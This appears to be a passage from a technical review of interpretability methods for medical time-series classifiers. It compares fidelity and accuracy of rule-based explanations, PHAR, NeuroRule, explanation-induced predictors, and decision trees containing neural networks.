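In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) later acknowledged that a single small tree is often not enough, since a strong penalty may greatly increase error in many domains. They proposed dividing the data into groups that experts already use, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalising a separate tree for each group. Each tree can then be short even if the whole network is complicated. A doctor treating one kind of patient needs to read only the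 tree for that group, although an auditor has to read all of them.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 breaths, and a rule list that copies it gives the same label for 950 of them, a fidelity of 95%. For the other 50 breaths, the rules give a reason for a label that the network did not choose. If the network controls the alarm, a nurse who relies on the rules is misinformed about 5% of the network's decisions.

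The accuracy of the rules could be anywhere from 87% to 97%, depending on how many breaths they label correctly among those where the two models disagree. Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one model is right about each of those breaths.

| The 50 breaths on which the models disagree | Fidelity of the rules | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Network right on all 50 | 95% | 87% |
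| Network right on 25 and wrong on 25 | 95% | 92% |
| Network wrong on all 50 | 95% | 97% |

The accuracies of the rules and the network can differ by at most 1 minus the fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity would repeat all 80 of the network's mistakes. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity, however. If a rule list also makes 80 mistakes, but on breaths the network classifies correctly, the two models disagree on 160 of the 1,000 breaths, so fidelity is only 84%.

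Software that runs both models can find the 50 cases where they disagree and withhold the explanation for them. But many of these are probably borderline cases, in which staff most need an explanation.

If the rules replace the network, their accuracy on the true labels matters and their fidelity to the network does not. If the network stays in use, rules with low fidelity do not reliably explain its decisions, even if the rules are accurate.

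### Interval rules from PHAR

A program can write a rule for each of a network's decisions instead of copying the whole network. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) start with SHAP or LIME, post-hoc methods that score how much each time step contributed to a decision. LIME gets these scores by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs for slightly altered copies of the series.

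PHAR keeps the highest-scoring time steps, for example the top tenth. It varies their values at random and records which variations leave the network's label unchanged. It uses these variations to derive an interval for each step, such as "the value at step 22 is between 0.15 and 0.97". The rule requires every value to fall within its interval.

The researchers describe each rule by its coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of test series that satisfy the rule, and confidence is the share of those series to which the network gives the same label. The table shows their rules for one heartbeat from the ECG200 dataset. Anchor is an older method that searches directly for if-then conditions.

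| Source of the rule | Conditions | Confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 2 | 90% | 20% |
| SHAP | 14 | 100% | 2% |
| LIME | 36 | 100% | 2% |
| SHAP and LIME, all conditions | 49 | 100% | 2% |

The 100% confidence means very little. ECG200 has 200 heartbeats, and a quarter of them were used for testing, so 2% coverage is a single heartbeat. That must be the heartbeat the rule was written to explain, so the confidence could only be 100%. The Anchor rule covers ten heartbeats, and the network gave nine of them the same label, so that rule provides at least some information about other heartbeats.

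Confidence also measures agreement with the network, not with the true label. The network was 86% accurate on this dataset, so even a rule with 100% confidence can reproduce the network's mistakes.

Mozolewski and colleagues tested PHAR on 43 archive datasets, 35 of them with a single signal. Anchor, LIME and SHAP each ran on only 25 to 28 of these, because the calculations took too long on some of the others. On the ten datasets where all three ran, the median values were:

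| Source of the rules | Conditions per rule | Confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1.9 | 88% | 20% |
| SHAP | 7.1 | 94% | 9% |
| LIME | 13.5 | 88% | 12% |

PHAR can also merge rules from several methods and prune conditions that add little. Across the datasets, the best pruning method reduced the median number of conditions per rule from 22.5 to 6.7. Median confidence rose from 86% to 94%, while coverage fell from 14% to 12%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose PHAR's settings using held-out test data.

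A rule with 12% coverage doesn't apply to most other series, so describing the whole network would require many such rules. PHAR therefore doesn't produce a rule-based model whose accuracy could be compared with the network's. The rules' conditions are also tied to fixed time steps. Mozolewski and colleagues did not ask medical or other experts to evaluate the rules, and they warn that SHAP and LIME can give unstable scores on noisy series.

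### Copying a network with NeuroRule

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) went further in *NeuroRule* and replaced networks with short rule sets. They trained small feed-forward networks on three medical tables, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. None of the data were sequences. An evolutionary program then combined and mutated 100 candidate rule sets over 200 generations, favoring those that agreed most often with the network. A second version also favored rule sets with fewer conditions.

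The researchers trained on patients whose measurements were all near the middle of the range and tested on similar patients and on patients with extreme values. They defined the middle range as 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. The table averages the accuracies over these three versions for the short rule sets. The last column shows rules that the same program evolved directly from the true labels.

| Dataset | Test patients | Network | Rules copied from the network | Rules from the labels |
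|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Typical | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Breast cancer | Extreme | 87.8% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Heart disease | Typical | 89.0% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Heart disease | Extreme | 74.7% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Diabetes | Typical | 73.4% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Diabetes | Extreme | 70.2% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

The copied rule sets averaged 2 conditions for breast cancer, 6 for heart disease and 10 for diabetes. Without a preference for short rule sets, they had 59 to 134 conditions and were often less accurate. Kodavanti and colleagues say their results challenge the trade-off between performance and explainability.

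Their evidence is strongest against a trade-off among rule sets, since the short ones often did better than the long ones. The comparison with the network is less clear, because the network was 0.8 to 2.6 points more accurate than the copied rules on typical patients but 0.4 to 9.4 points less accurate on extreme ones. The network used standard settings and no reported tuning, so a better one might have done well on both groups. The researchers picked the rule set with the highest accuracy on typical patients from each run. If they used the test patients for this, the rules' scores on that group are somewhat too high.

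Copying the network had no clear benefit when the rule sets were short. Rules evolved from the labels were within half a point of the copied rules in every row of the table. This fits Rudin and colleagues' view that a task may have a simple, accurate solution even if a particular network is hard to copy.

The study reports the rules' accuracy but not their fidelity (how often they agree with the network), although the accuracies set an upper limit on it. In one version of the breast-cancer data, the network was 75.9% accurate on extreme patients and the copied rules were 92.5% accurate, so the two agreed on at most 83.4% of those patients. The rules classified these patients much more accurately than the network did, which also makes them a poor description of it.

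Copying is more useful when the original data are unavailable, for example when a hospital has only a supplier's finished model. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by generating random patients and using the network to label them. The resulting rules, evolved for accuracy alone, were 1.5 to 5 points less accurate on typical patients than rules copied from the network using real patients' measurements. The random patients probably included combinations of measurements that were absent from the network's training data, so its labels for them were less reliable.

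Applying NeuroRule to an LSTM would take further work. The rule language can include values from earlier time steps, but the researchers did not test this option, and they list recurrent networks as future work.

### Turning explanations into predictors

If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, we should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested several post-hoc methods this way on 13 tabular datasets. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, showing how the feature's value changes the prediction. To predict a new case, they read each feature's contribution off its curve and added the contributions to the average prediction.

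Suppose the average predicted risk of diabetes is 0.35. If, according to the curves, a patient's blood sugar adds 0.20 and their age adds 0.05, the predicted risk is 0.60. Only the average in this calculation is fitted to the true labels, so a good score has to come from the explanation.

The table gives average AUROCs for the classification tasks. The additive model also sums one curve per feature, but the researchers fitted its curves directly to the labels.

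| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

The black box leads the additive model by 0.017 and the SHAP predictor by 0.022. The black-box score is an average over random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, so the best of these probably leads by more. The additive model, like a scorecard, is interpretable by design but not rule-based.

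Despite the similar AUROC, the SHAP predictor accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the black box's outputs over all 13 datasets. To check that this score reflected the explanations, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve. The predictions then became worse than always guessing the average output.

The remaining variation includes interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Selbæk and Hammer proved that if the features are independent, adding up their average effects gives the best summary without interactions. Neighboring values in a sequence are rarely independent, and interactions can determine the label completely. Suppose each step is equally likely to be A or B, regardless of the others, and the label depends on whether the number of As is odd. Changing any one step reverses the label, but each step's average effect is zero. Every curve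 would be flat and the predictor could only guess, even if the network were always right. The small losses on tabular data are therefore weak evidence about explanations of LSTMs or TCNs.

### When an imperfect explanation may be acceptable

Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies to every method in which the network still makes the decisions. An explanation with less than perfect fidelity is wrong about some of those decisions, and if its fidelity were perfect, people could use the explanation instead of the network.

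Selbæk and Hammer reply that a black box with post-hoc explanations can keep its higher accuracy while losing little of the information an interpretable model would provide. This argument is reasonable if the loss is measured and small, and the network is clearly more accurate. Suppose a network is 97% accurate on 1,000 breaths, the best available rule list is 90% accurate, and an explanation of the network has 95% fidelity. The network would mislabel 30 breaths, and 50 of its decisions would come with a misleading explanation. The rule list would mislabel 100 breaths, but its stated reason would always be the real one. Many hospitals would accept 50 misleading explanations to avoid 70 wrong labels.

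If the network were only 91% accurate, it would prevent just 10 wrong labels while still giving 50 misleading explanations. The gap between the decision tree and the LSTM for newborns' breaths was similarly small, at 1 to 2 points, so the case for a black box is weaker there. Selbæk and Hammer also acknowledge that fidelity does not establish whether people can audit or contest a decision. A patient appealing a decision needs the actual reason for it, and an average fidelity of 95% doesn't show whether the explanation of that particular decision is correct.

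### Decision trees that contain networks

Rules and a network can also produce a decision together, so that part of the actual computation is readable. The logic networks trained directly on labels need no separate explanation because they become rules themselves. Pagliarini and colleagues instead put GRUs inside their temporal decision trees, whose conditions describe intervals and the order in which they occur.

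One option is to put a network at each leaf of a decision tree. The tree sorts the series into groups using temporal-logic conditions, and the network at the leaf then assigns the label. A doctor can read the conditions that put a recording in its group, such as "a loud interval overlaps a later quiet one", but not why the network labeled it healthy or ill, so the tree no longer gives a readable rule for each class.

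Each leaf also receives only a fraction of the training data. In Pagliarini and colleagues' experiments on coughs and breathing, a leaf could contain as few as 8 recordings. To reduce this problem, they train one network on all the data, copy it to both branches of each split, and continue training each copy on the examples in its branch.

A network can also supply features for the tree's splits. Before the tree is built, an encoder network learns to compress stretches of each signal into a few numbers from which another network can reconstruct them. The tree can then test these numbers alongside ordinary features such as the minimum and maximum. Readers can still see the whole path to a label, including the order of the intervals, but a condition such as "the encoder's third number exceeds 0.4" has no obvious meaning.

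Pagliarini and colleagues also tried placing a network at the root, where it assigns weights to several trees. Suppose three trees have weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If the first predicts "ill" and the other two predict "healthy", the combined prediction is "healthy", by 0.55 to 0.45. A person can read the rules in each tree but can't see why the network gave it that weight.

The researchers describe their experiments as initial and did not aim for the highest possible accuracy. After smoothing, the recordings of coughs and breaths in the first set of experiments were only 5 to 9 time steps long, so these tests provide little evidence about performance on long sequences.

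A network at a leaf is most attractive if the other leaves don't need one. A leaf whose network always gives the same answer is equivalent to an ordinary leaf, so a designer could keep networks only for the groups that the rules separate badly. Suppose 800 of 1,000 breaths reach ordinary leaves that are 98% accurate, and 200 reach a leaf where a network is 85% accurate. The combined model makes 16 + 30 = 46 mistakes, an accuracy of 95.4%. If the tree labelled the difficult 200 itself with 70% accuracy, the total would be 76 mistakes, or 92.4%. The rules fully explain 80% of the combined model's decisions, and staff can see from the leaf which decisions those are. The other 20%, which are the hardest cases, still depend on a black box.
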